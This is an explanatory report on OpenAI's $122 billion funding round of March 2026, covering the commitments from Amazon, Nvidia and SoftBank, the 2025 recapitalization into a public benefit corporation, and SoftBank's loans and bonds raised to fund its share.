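# OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026 and its $852 billion valuation

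## OpenAI and its fundraising before 2026

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On March 31, 2026, it closed a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion "post-money", meaning the valuation includes the new money. The $122 billion is committed capital, which investors have contracted to pay, whether or not they have paid it yet. OpenAI (2026) named Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank as the anchors of the round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and the other two $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), so the three account for about nine-tenths of the total.

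### What OpenAI sells, and why it needs so much capital

OpenAI mainly sells access to its AI models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Consumers reach the models through ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers at the time of the round. Companies buy ChatGPT for their staff. Software developers pay to use the models inside their own products through a connection called an API (application programming interface), and programmers use Codex, a tool that writes and changes code. OpenAI had also begun to test advertising.

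AI models are expensive both to develop and to supply, whereas ordinary software is expensive to write but costs very little to supply to one more customer. To train a model, a developer runs many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Every answer the model then produces uses chips again, so costs grow with use, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The industry calls this chip and data center capacity "compute", and a company has to buy or rent much of it before it has the customers who might pay for it.

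In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit use and run its systems slowly. He said that making its services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions.

### Shares, rounds and preferred stock

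A company that needs more money than its customers bring in can borrow or sell shares, which are units of ownership. Someone who holds 5% of the shares has a claim on 5% of whatever the company turns out to be worth. OpenAI is a private company, so its shares aren't listed on a stock exchange and have no daily market price. Private companies sell new shares in funding rounds, in which a group of investors negotiates a price with the company and buys the shares from it. Earlier owners then own a smaller percentage of a company that has more cash.

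Investors in such rounds usually buy preferred stock, which often carries a liquidation preference that common stock lacks. The terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) included a "1x" preference, which entitles the holder to get its original investment back before common shareholders receive anything. If an investor pays $10 billion for 5% of a company that is later sold for $100 billion, the preference lets it take $10 billion instead of $5 billion. If the company sells for $400 billion, the investor would convert to common stock and take $20 billion. The preference therefore matters mainly when a company sells for less than the valuation at which the investor bought in. SoftBank would lose its preference if OpenAI listed on an exchange, because its shares would automatically convert to common stock.

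### From donations to capped profits

For its first three years OpenAI could do none of this, because it was a nonprofit and had no shares to sell. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a research laboratory that relied on donations. OpenAI (2015) announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud companies also gave computing credits and discounts, including $1.8 million worth from Amazon.

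The founders had assumed that progress would depend more on good researchers' ideas than on large computing clusters. By 2019 they had changed their minds. They estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", would cost roughly $10 billion, and they did not think they could raise that much from donors.

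OpenAI set up a new company, OpenAI LP, under its nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. On these terms the company raised a little over $100 million, and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

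A cap of 100 times the original investment was generous for the people who invested in 2019, but it suited later and larger investors much less well. They paid a higher price, accepted a lower multiple and could still lose everything, while the cap limited their gains from the rare enormous success that is supposed to make up for that risk. Separate caps also meant that two investors who had put in the same sum could hold claims of different value, which made the claims hard to price and even harder to list on an exchange.

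### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion (OpenAI, *New funding to scale the benefits of AI*, 2024). The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part, according to a source who spoke to O'Brien (2024) for *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*. Investors could withdraw their money if OpenAI failed to convert into a for-profit company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached*. That December OpenAI acknowledged publicly that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

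OpenAI announced its next round, $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, on March 31, 2025 in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). According to SoftBank Group's own disclosure, it agreed to provide $10 billion in April 2025, with co-investors supplying part of it. In December it would provide up to $30 billion more if OpenAI had by then completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", and only $10 billion if it had not. (A waterfall is the order and proportions in which money is paid out to those with a claim on it.) OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion, half the round, if it kept its capped profits. The deadline was also tighter than the two years investors had previously given it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025).

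In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their stock to investors including Thrive, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The price valued the company at $500 billion, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025). The amount matched the 2024 round, but this was a secondary sale of existing shares, so OpenAI received none of the money. OpenAI had allowed sales of more than $10 billion, and Ghaffary's source saw the shortfall as a possible sign that staff had confidence in the business.

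| Date | Transaction | Amount | Valuation | Who received the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Funding round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Funding round, payable in parts | $40 billion | $300 billion | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Employee share sale | about $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Current and former employees | Ghaffary |

### The reorganization of October 2025

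OpenAI planned to meet the investors' condition by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation issues ordinary shares and can list them, and it differs from other for-profit companies mainly in its directors' duties. For companies incorporated in Delaware, Section 365 of the state's code requires directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit written into its founding certificate. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported that a Delaware court held in July 2026 that these directors need not maximize stockholder value even when they approve a change of control. Buyers of OpenAI shares accept this rule, and their returns are not capped.

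The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, pressed OpenAI to change it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which under OpenAI's stated mission are all of humanity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but that the caps would still be removed. Altman wrote in his letter that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies".

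Investors had little reason to object to the revised plan, even though press reports had described their condition as a conversion to a for-profit company. SoftBank's condition concerned the waterfall, meaning who gets paid and how much, and OpenAI could satisfy it without changing who appointed the board. The Information reported at the time that OpenAI believed the revised plan would meet its commitments to Thrive and SoftBank. Removing the caps also made a stock market listing possible again, which the private investors generally wanted.

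The reorganization took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Jennings did not object, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what she obtained in return. The Foundation alone appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

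According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which is 26% of the $500 billion valuation used in the employee sale. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

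For the nonprofit, this was an exchange that was not clearly good or bad. Under the old rules it had a claim on everything above the caps, which would have been worth most in the extreme success OpenAI said it was aiming for, and perhaps nothing in a merely good outcome. Now it owns the warrant and a fixed stake whose value rises and falls with everyone else's. OpenAI describes all holders as owning "the same type of traditional stock". That is accurate about how they share in growth but otherwise slightly imprecise, because SoftBank's contract entitled it to preferred shares.

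Microsoft supported the change and signed a new agreement with OpenAI on the same day. The deal lifted long-standing restrictions on OpenAI's ability to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, according to the companies' joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025). That right would have been awkward to combine with a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing.

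SoftBank's board had approved a second installment of $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, a person with knowledge of the decision told Muppidi in *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*. SoftBank paid it on December 26, 2025, within two months of the restructuring. With the $7.5 billion SoftBank had invested in April and $11 billion from co-investors, the round came to $41 billion, slightly more than planned. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put its resulting stake at about 11%.

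OpenAI could now sell shares on familiar terms, and it soon did. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, more than twice what the company's two previous rounds had raised together. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion "pre-money", before counting the new funds, which was nearly 50% more than the valuation at which employees had sold shares in October. SoftBank agreed to buy preferred shares in OpenAI Group PBC, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI expected more financial investors to join, and by the end of March they had added $12 billion, bringing the round to $122 billion.

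## What the $122 billion of committed capital consisted of

Investors who commit capital sign a contract to buy shares, but the contract may let them pay months or years later, or not at all if certain conditions aren't met. The amount committed can therefore be much larger than the cash a company has received. A commitment is still firmer than a letter of intent, which describes a deal companies hope to make but usually doesn't oblige them to make it.

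When OpenAI announced that it had "closed" the round, it could have finished signing up investors while large payments were still to come. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement with OpenAI dated February 27, uses "closing" more narrowly to mean any occasion on which Amazon pays and receives shares, and it provides for "one or more" closings.

On the day it closed the round, OpenAI also announced that it had enlarged its revolving credit facility to about $4.7 billion. A group of banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Goldman Sachs, agreed to lend up to that limit, and OpenAI can borrow, repay and borrow again. It had borrowed nothing under the facility at the time. The $4.7 billion is not part of the $122 billion, and would not have been even if OpenAI had borrowed all of it, because the company must repay a loan and the lenders receive no shares.

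### Who committed the money

The round grew during negotiations. In late January 2026, OpenAI planned to raise up to $100 billion, with as much as half coming from Amazon, according to a person cited in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026). A month later, the three largest investors had agreed to invest a combined $110 billion. The last $12 billion came in March from Microsoft, investment firms and individuals.

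OpenAI published an amount for only one group of investors in that $12 billion, individuals who invested through their banks, who contributed more than $3 billion. That leaves less than $9 billion for Microsoft and at least 24 investment firms. Five of the firms co-led the round with SoftBank: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, the private equity firm TPG, and T. Rowe Price, which invested for accounts it advises. The others included BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital, and the Singaporean state investor Temasek.

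Amazon was the largest investor in the round but did not co-lead it. The five firms that co-led it with SoftBank supplied less than 8% of the total between them. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms that the others accept, and often puts in the most money.

In February, Microsoft had not joined the round but still had an option to do so, according to a CNBC report relayed by the technology news site GeekWire. In March, OpenAI acknowledged Microsoft's "continued participation" but gave no figure. If the three largest commitments had not changed, Microsoft invested at most about $9 billion, and probably far less, because two dozen other investors shared the same sum.

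### How much was due at closing

Amazon divided its $50 billion into two parts. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Amazon had to invest $15 billion on March 31, 2026, subject to certain closing conditions. It promised the other $35 billion under a separate agreement that allowed payment as late as the end of 2028. Amazon's first-quarter accounts (2026) confirmed that it had paid the $15 billion. They also warned shareholders that its possible losses on investments such as OpenAI included future funding commitments as well as money already invested, so Amazon treated the unpaid part as a real exposure even though it might never have to pay it.

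Nvidia's timetable is less clear. Its quarterly reports give only totals for all the private companies it backs, but these put an upper limit on what it can have paid OpenAI. Nvidia (2026) invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter that ended on April 26. The quarter began in January, before Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI, so it covers every payment Nvidia could have made under the agreement by April 26. Even if all $18.6 billion went to OpenAI, which is unlikely, Nvidia still owed it at least $11.4 billion. Nvidia had a further $27 billion of investment commitments at that date, subject to contingencies, which it expected to pay by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027.

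The next quarter's figures don't show when Nvidia finished paying. Nvidia (2026) reported that it had added a net $31 billion to its holdings in private companies between late January and July 26. It could have paid OpenAI in full by then only if OpenAI accounted for almost all of that increase. Nvidia still had $25 billion of equity commitments to AI model makers, firms that finance infrastructure and other private companies, with $18 billion due before the end of the fiscal year. Some of the $25 billion may well have been for OpenAI.

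| Investor | Committed | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on March 31, 2026; $35 billion later, with the commitment ending on December 31, 2028 | Amazon |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | At most $18.6 billion by April 26, 2026; at least $11.4 billion later | Calculated from Nvidia |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | In instalments | SoftBank Group |
| Microsoft, investment firms and individuals | about $12 billion | Not disclosed | OpenAI |

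Amazon's $35 billion and Nvidia's $11.4 billion add up to $46.4 billion, so at least 38% of the $122 billion was still unpaid when OpenAI announced that the round had closed. That figure excludes any instalments SoftBank still owed.

### Amazon's contract for the second $35 billion

Amazon first paid $15 billion for 21,812,252 shares of Series C preferred stock, the class OpenAI sold in this round. The equity commitment letter, which Amazon filed as an exhibit to its Form 8-K, covers another 50,895,254 shares for $34,999,999,447.98. The price is about $688 a share in both cases. GeekWire noted that the second total is just under $35 billion because the share price does not divide evenly into that amount.

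Under the letter, Amazon has one way to buy the second block voluntarily and must buy it if either of two events occurs. One is a milestone called a "Mandatory Funding Event". The other is a stock market listing, either through an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, or through a direct listing.

| Route | What starts it | How much Amazon buys | Deadline |
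|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's choice | Amazon gives notice at any time before a listing | All or any part of the remaining shares | Sixth business day after the notice |
| Milestone | OpenAI gives notice that the event has occurred | All the remaining shares | Five business days after the notice |
| Listing | OpenAI gives notice that it intends to list | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its Form S-1, whichever is later |

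A Form S-1 is the registration document that a company must file with the SEC before an IPO. Companies can first submit it confidentially. Amazon was entitled to notice of a planned listing after that confidential filing and at least six weeks before the expected date, so OpenAI would normally receive the $35 billion before its shares began to trade. If a condition delayed the purchase until after the listing, Amazon would instead receive publicly traded common stock at the same effective price.

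The fixed price made the voluntary route valuable to Amazon. If OpenAI's shares had risen by half in 2027, Amazon could have paid $35 billion for shares worth $52.5 billion. If the shares had fallen, it could have waited, and the commitment would have lapsed at the end of 2028 unless OpenAI reached the milestone or prepared to list. The letter also protected Amazon if OpenAI later sold shares cheaply. Series C shareholders may then be entitled to convert their stock into common stock on better terms, and Amazon would get the same improvement on shares it had not yet bought.

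Amazon's commitment was less useful to OpenAI than cash. OpenAI could trigger the payment by preparing to list its shares, but not simply by asking for the money when it ran short. Amazon did not have to buy if OpenAI was in bankruptcy or had entered an arrangement with its creditors, so the commitment was least reliable when OpenAI would have most needed the money. Amazon was also not obliged to buy if OpenAI had signed an agreement to sell itself, though Amazon could still choose to buy before the sale was completed.

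The purchase also required regulatory approvals. On the day the two companies signed the letter, their affiliates signed a cloud services contract and a joint collaboration agreement, under which Amazon would offer services that use OpenAI's models. Amazon's commitment to buy the remaining shares would end if either side validly ended the collaboration agreement. GeekWire pointed out that outsiders could not tell how easily that might happen, because the agreement is not public. Amazon also redacted two closing conditions in the letter under the heading "Commercial Agreements".

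If the conditions were met, however, Amazon could not easily back out. The buyer named in the letter is a subsidiary, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings, but the parent company guaranteed its payments. OpenAI could ask a court to order Amazon to complete the purchase. It could also seek damages up to the unpaid amount, or more in cases of intentional fraud or willful misconduct. Because the promise was legally enforceable, it is reasonable to call the $35 billion committed, even though it was conditional.

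### The undisclosed milestone

Amazon redacted the definition of the mandatory funding event before publishing the letter, stating that the information it removed was not material and was of a type it treats as confidential. In its Form 8-K, Amazon said only that OpenAI had to meet "specified milestones".

Several news organizations reported that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Information wrote in February that the conditions could include a listing or AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), a blog post by a financial data company, attributes a similar account to the Financial Times, and heise online's *Record Funding* attributes one to Bloomberg. These reports are some evidence, but they may rest on the same few sources and cannot be confirmed from the published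 contract.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's contract had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about agreements that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, whereas the reported condition would make Amazon pay when OpenAI reached it, so his statement and the report could both be true.

The letter required OpenAI to notify Amazon within two business days of the milestone, which suggests that it was an event with an identifiable date. If the milestone was AGI, the contract presumably set a concrete test for it, because people in the field disagree about what the term means. Amazon's press release said the company expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months". That would have been a bold forecast if everything had depended on AGI, but the companies may have been thinking of a listing. AGI under some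 contractual definition remains plausible, though nobody outside the deal can check it.

### How Amazon paid the rest

Amazon completed its investment more than two years before the deadline and before OpenAI had gone public. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS, citing Amazon's July 31 SEC filing. The Information noted that Amazon gave no reason for completing the investment.

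Amazon's second-quarter payment covered only about two-fifths of the remaining shares, whereas either the milestone or a listing would have obliged it to buy all of them. The letter allows a partial purchase if Amazon chooses to make one, or if the law lets it buy some of the shares but not yet the rest. So Amazon probably either chose to buy early or bought as much as regulators then allowed, though this isn't certain because Amazon blacked out a few words at the end of the milestone clause. The $21.3 billion payment covered all the shares that were left and could have been either another voluntary purchase or a response to the milestone.

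In May, Calcbench argued that Amazon was obliged to invest only $15 billion unless OpenAI listed its shares or achieved AGI. This was a fair warning about headlines that treated $50 billion as certain, but it left out Amazon's right to buy at any time. Within three months Amazon had paid the full amount, giving up the chance to wait until 2028 to see whether OpenAI's shares were still worth the price.

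### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

Nvidia had earlier announced a much larger investment that never became committed capital. On September 22, 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia published a letter of intent to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. The companies wrote that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as the systems came into use, and that they aimed to start the first of them in the second half of 2026.

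Nvidia would have provided $10 billion when the companies signed a final contract and further instalments as OpenAI completed each gigawatt, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped*. Nine-tenths of the money thus depended on data centers that did not yet exist. The companies wrote only that Nvidia "intends" to invest "up to $100 billion", with no minimum, whereas Amazon's contract specified a number of shares, a price and deadlines.

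Nvidia's shares nevertheless rose 4% on the announcement. Fortune (2025) reported, after comments by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, that the companies had still not signed a definitive agreement by early December. Nvidia had warned in its quarterly report that it could not be sure any such investment would be completed "on expected terms, if at all".

At the end of January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). He added that Nvidia would "absolutely" take part in OpenAI's current round, probably with its largest investment ever. Huang was right about the legal position, but people understandably took the announcement as a commitment because the two companies had jointly published a dollar figure and a starting date.

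By February 20 the companies had dropped the plan in favor of a simpler $30 billion share purchase, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). OpenAI had never had an enforceable claim to the full $100 billion, so the change was not a $70 billion loss. The new deal may even have brought in more money in the short run, because the old plan would have paid OpenAI $10 billion at signing and then nothing until it had a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems running.

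### In what sense the round was a record

Many reports called the round a record, but they did not all make the same comparison. Bloomberg Law described it as OpenAI's largest round "by far"; the previous one had raised $41 billion. heise online put "Record Funding" in its headline but then called the round one of the largest in history. OpenAI did not use the word "record" for the round in its announcement.

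The round was arguably the largest private technology deal on record when it was announced. OpenAI's 2025 round had been the largest when it closed, according to Briefly's *OpenAI snags $110 billion in investments from Amazon, Nvidia, and Softbank*, and the new round was about three times as large. Both totals included money that investors would pay later, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

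Nvidia's letter of intent had briefly seemed to set a higher record. In September 2025 the Financial Times said the plan would be the largest investment ever made in a private company if Nvidia paid the full $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Invest Up to $100 Billion in OpenAI*. Nvidia never paid the full amount, so the plan does not count. The March 2026 round is larger than OpenAI's 2025 round even if only money already paid is counted, because Amazon alone had paid $50 billion by the end of July 2026, more than all the investors in the 2025 round combined.

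## How SoftBank borrowed to pay its share

SoftBank borrowed all of the $30 billion it put into the round. Investing borrowed money is called leverage, and it increases both gains and losses. An investor with $100 who borrows another $100 can buy $200 of shares. If the shares rise by 30%, the investor can sell them, repay the loan and keep $160, a gain of 60% on the original $100. If they fall by 30%, the investor is left with $40, a loss of 60%. Interest makes both results somewhat worse. If the shares fall by more than half, the investor owes more than they are worth.

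Borrowing also adds a timing problem, because a borrower has to repay on a fixed date, whatever the shares are worth by then, and can't wait years for a fallen price to recover as an investor using its own money could. The problem is worse with OpenAI's shares because they are unlisted, so SoftBank could not count on selling them quickly to repay a loan.

### Three instalments at one price

SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion through its Vision Fund 2, in payments of $10 billion on each of April 1, July 1 and October 1, 2026, Japan time. It would pay the same price each time, based on the $730 billion pre-money valuation, even if OpenAI's value changed. The three payments would raise its total investment from $34.6 billion to $64.6 billion and its stake from about 11% to about 13%, according to SoftBank Group. The stake would rise by only about two percentage points because the round's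 new shares diluted SoftBank's existing holding.

SoftBank had to pay on fixed dates, subject to customary closing conditions, while Amazon could choose when to buy most of its shares. A stock market listing by OpenAI could only have brought SoftBank's later payments forward. OpenAI did not have to reach any milestone to get SoftBank's money.

SoftBank made its first payment when the round closed, leaving it with $20 billion to pay. Together with Amazon and Nvidia, it had yet to pay at least $66 billion, or 54% of the $122 billion.

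SoftBank paid the last $10 billion on October 1, as planned. It used money from bonds it had announced a week earlier, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体's *软银完成对OpenAI追加投资最后一笔100亿美元，累计投资达646亿美元*. 财闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reported that the results SoftBank published on November 10 confirmed all three payments and their dates. By October, Amazon and SoftBank had together paid $80 billion of the $122 billion.

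### The bridge loan

SoftBank signed a bridge loan for up to $40 billion on March 27, five days before the first instalment was due. A bridge loan is short-term and covers a payment while the borrower arranges longer-term money. The lenders were JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the Japanese banks Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG. The loan was unsecured and had to be repaid by March 25, 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). During the loan talks, Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks Record Loan of Up to $40 Billion for OpenAI Stake* (2026) reported that the loan would be SoftBank's largest ever denominated solely in dollars.

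SoftBank could hardly have paid its share from its own cash. Its cash position fell from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion (about $14 billion) in the quarter that ended in June, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. For the second half of the year, it had promised $20 billion to OpenAI and $8.5 billion for two acquisitions, ABB's robotics business and the infrastructure investor DigitalBridge, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). SoftBank's policy also requires it to hold enough cash to cover two years of bond redemptions.

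SoftBank borrowed $10 billion under the bridge facility for each of the first two instalments, on the day it paid them, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). By September it had drawn $30 billion in all, equal to the price of all three OpenAI instalments, but it had paid only two by then and raised the money for the third elsewhere. The other $10 billion presumably went to general corporate purposes, which the loan agreement also allowed.

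### The loan secured on OpenAI shares

In April, SoftBank asked lenders for another $10 billion and offered some of its OpenAI shares as collateral. This was a margin loan, in which the borrower may have to provide more collateral or repay early if the shares lose value. The Next Web calculated that SoftBank's stake was worth roughly $110 billion at the round's price, about eleven times the loan. Lenders would normally be very comfortable with that ratio.

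Lenders hesitated because they could not agree on what shares in a private company were worth as collateral. SoftBank cut its request to $6 billion in May, then returned to $10 billion in July with a guarantee from the parent company, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. The guarantee meant lenders could claim the money from SoftBank itself if the OpenAI shares did not cover the debt. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Reuters, says this answered the main objection to the earlier version.

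The proposed interest rate also reflected the lenders' caution. In April, SoftBank was offering to pay 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. In 2018 it had borrowed $8 billion against its shares in the Chinese company Alibaba at 1.5 points above the benchmark of the time. Alibaba's shares traded daily in New York, so a lender could have sold them at a known price.

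SoftBank signed the loan on August 5 with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and the investment firm Apollo, and planned to draw the money that month. The loan runs for two years, according to 智通财经's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026). SoftBank may have to add cash collateral or repay early in some circumstances, such as a sharp drop in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares.

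The guarantee made the loan possible, but it also left SoftBank liable for the whole $10 billion. Without it, SoftBank might have been able to surrender the pledged shares in a crash and owe nothing more, which is one of the attractions of borrowing against a single asset.

### Replacing short-term debt with longer debt

In September, SoftBank told the bridge lenders that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on September 15, six months early. It had drawn $30 billion and already repaid $4.1 billion. SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) did not identify the source of the money, but SoftBank's other borrowing is a fairly good indication.

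Besides the $10 billion it had raised against its OpenAI shares, SoftBank had just obtained a two-year, $11.87 billion loan from about 20 banks, according to people cited in Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). While SoftBank was still negotiating that loan, Outlook Business reported that part of it could go toward the bridge debt. The two loans total $21.9 billion, or 84% of the amount due. SoftBank also sold ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) of bonds to Japanese retail investors in September, which could have covered the rest. So it probably repaid the bridge debt mostly with money borrowed from other lenders, which gave it about another year and a half to repay.

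SoftBank took on more debt to pay the last instalment, disclosing on September 24 that it had issued $11.1 billion of dollar and euro bonds. The dollar bonds totalled $10 billion: $1 billion for three and a half years at 8.625%, $4.5 billion for five and a half years at 9.25%, and $4.5 billion for seven and a half years at 9.75%, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*. Reuters called the sale the largest ever of high-yield corporate bonds, according to IT之家's *软银完成对OpenAI最后一笔投资，300亿美元承诺全部到位* (2026). High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower more likely to default.

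| Borrowing in 2026 | Amount | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March | $30 billion drawn of $40 billion available | March 2027, but SoftBank chose to repay in September 2026 | SoftBank Group |
| Loan secured on OpenAI shares, August | $10 billion | August 2028 | 智通财经 |
| Loan from about 20 banks, September | $11.87 billion | September 2028 | Business Standard |
| Dollar and euro bonds, September | $11.1 billion | 2030 to 2034 | KSL |

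Interest on the dollar bonds alone comes to about $940 million a year. SoftBank has to pay that in cash, but a rise in the value of its OpenAI shares produces no cash until it sells some. The last instalment will earn more than it costs only if the shares gain more than 9.4% a year on average.

*孙正义又去借钱了，百亿美元继续押注OpenAI* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, emphasized that SoftBank was due to receive the bond money on September 29 and pay it to OpenAI on October 1, only two days later. This is weaker evidence of distress than it sounds, since a company that borrows for a known payment saves interest by borrowing as late as it safely can. The commentary also warned about debt due in March 2027, but SoftBank had by then given notice that it would repay the bridge loan. Its more general point, that SoftBank was funding a long-term investment with debts that fall due sooner, still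 holds for the two-year loans.

### What a 30% fall in OpenAI's value would do

At the end of June 2026, SoftBank had invested $44.6 billion in OpenAI and valued its stake at $89.6 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2026). The $45 billion gain is nearly all on paper. SoftBank recorded $43.9 billion of it in the year to March 2026 and none in the following quarter.

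If the July and October instalments are added at cost, the stake was worth $109.6 billion, which is close to 13% of $852 billion. The effect of a 30% fall would then be as follows:

| | Before | After a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Value of OpenAI | $852 billion | $596 billion |
| Value of SoftBank's stake | $109.6 billion | $76.7 billion |
| Amount SoftBank invested | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
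| Gain | $45.0 billion | $12.1 billion |

SoftBank would lose $32.9 billion, almost three-quarters of its gain, but would still be ahead on the investment. A fall of about 41%, to a valuation of roughly $500 billion, would eliminate the gain.

If OpenAI's valuation fell 30%, the shares SoftBank bought in 2026 at the round's full price would be worth $21 billion, and SoftBank would still owe the $30 billion it had borrowed to buy them. Its earlier shares would do much better because they were cheaper, and they would protect SoftBank's overall position. The fall might also be sharp enough to let the margin lenders demand more cash, which SoftBank would have to find just when its largest private investment had become harder to sell or borrow against.

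Under its accounting rules, SoftBank reports changes in the value of its OpenAI stake as profit or loss every quarter, so it would have to include the $32.9 billion in its results even if it sold nothing.

### Credit ratings and SoftBank's debt ratio

The rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank, a warning that a downgrade may follow, in the week the company signed the bridge loan. S&P was concerned that the size of the OpenAI investment could leave SoftBank short of cash and lower the quality of its assets, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026). SoftBank's rating was still BB+ in September, one step below investment grade.

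S&P analyst Makiko Yoshimura considered the chip designer Arm, which is about 90% owned by SoftBank, financially sound. But she called OpenAI very fragile, a start-up that faced intense competition and could be overtaken by newer AI technology.

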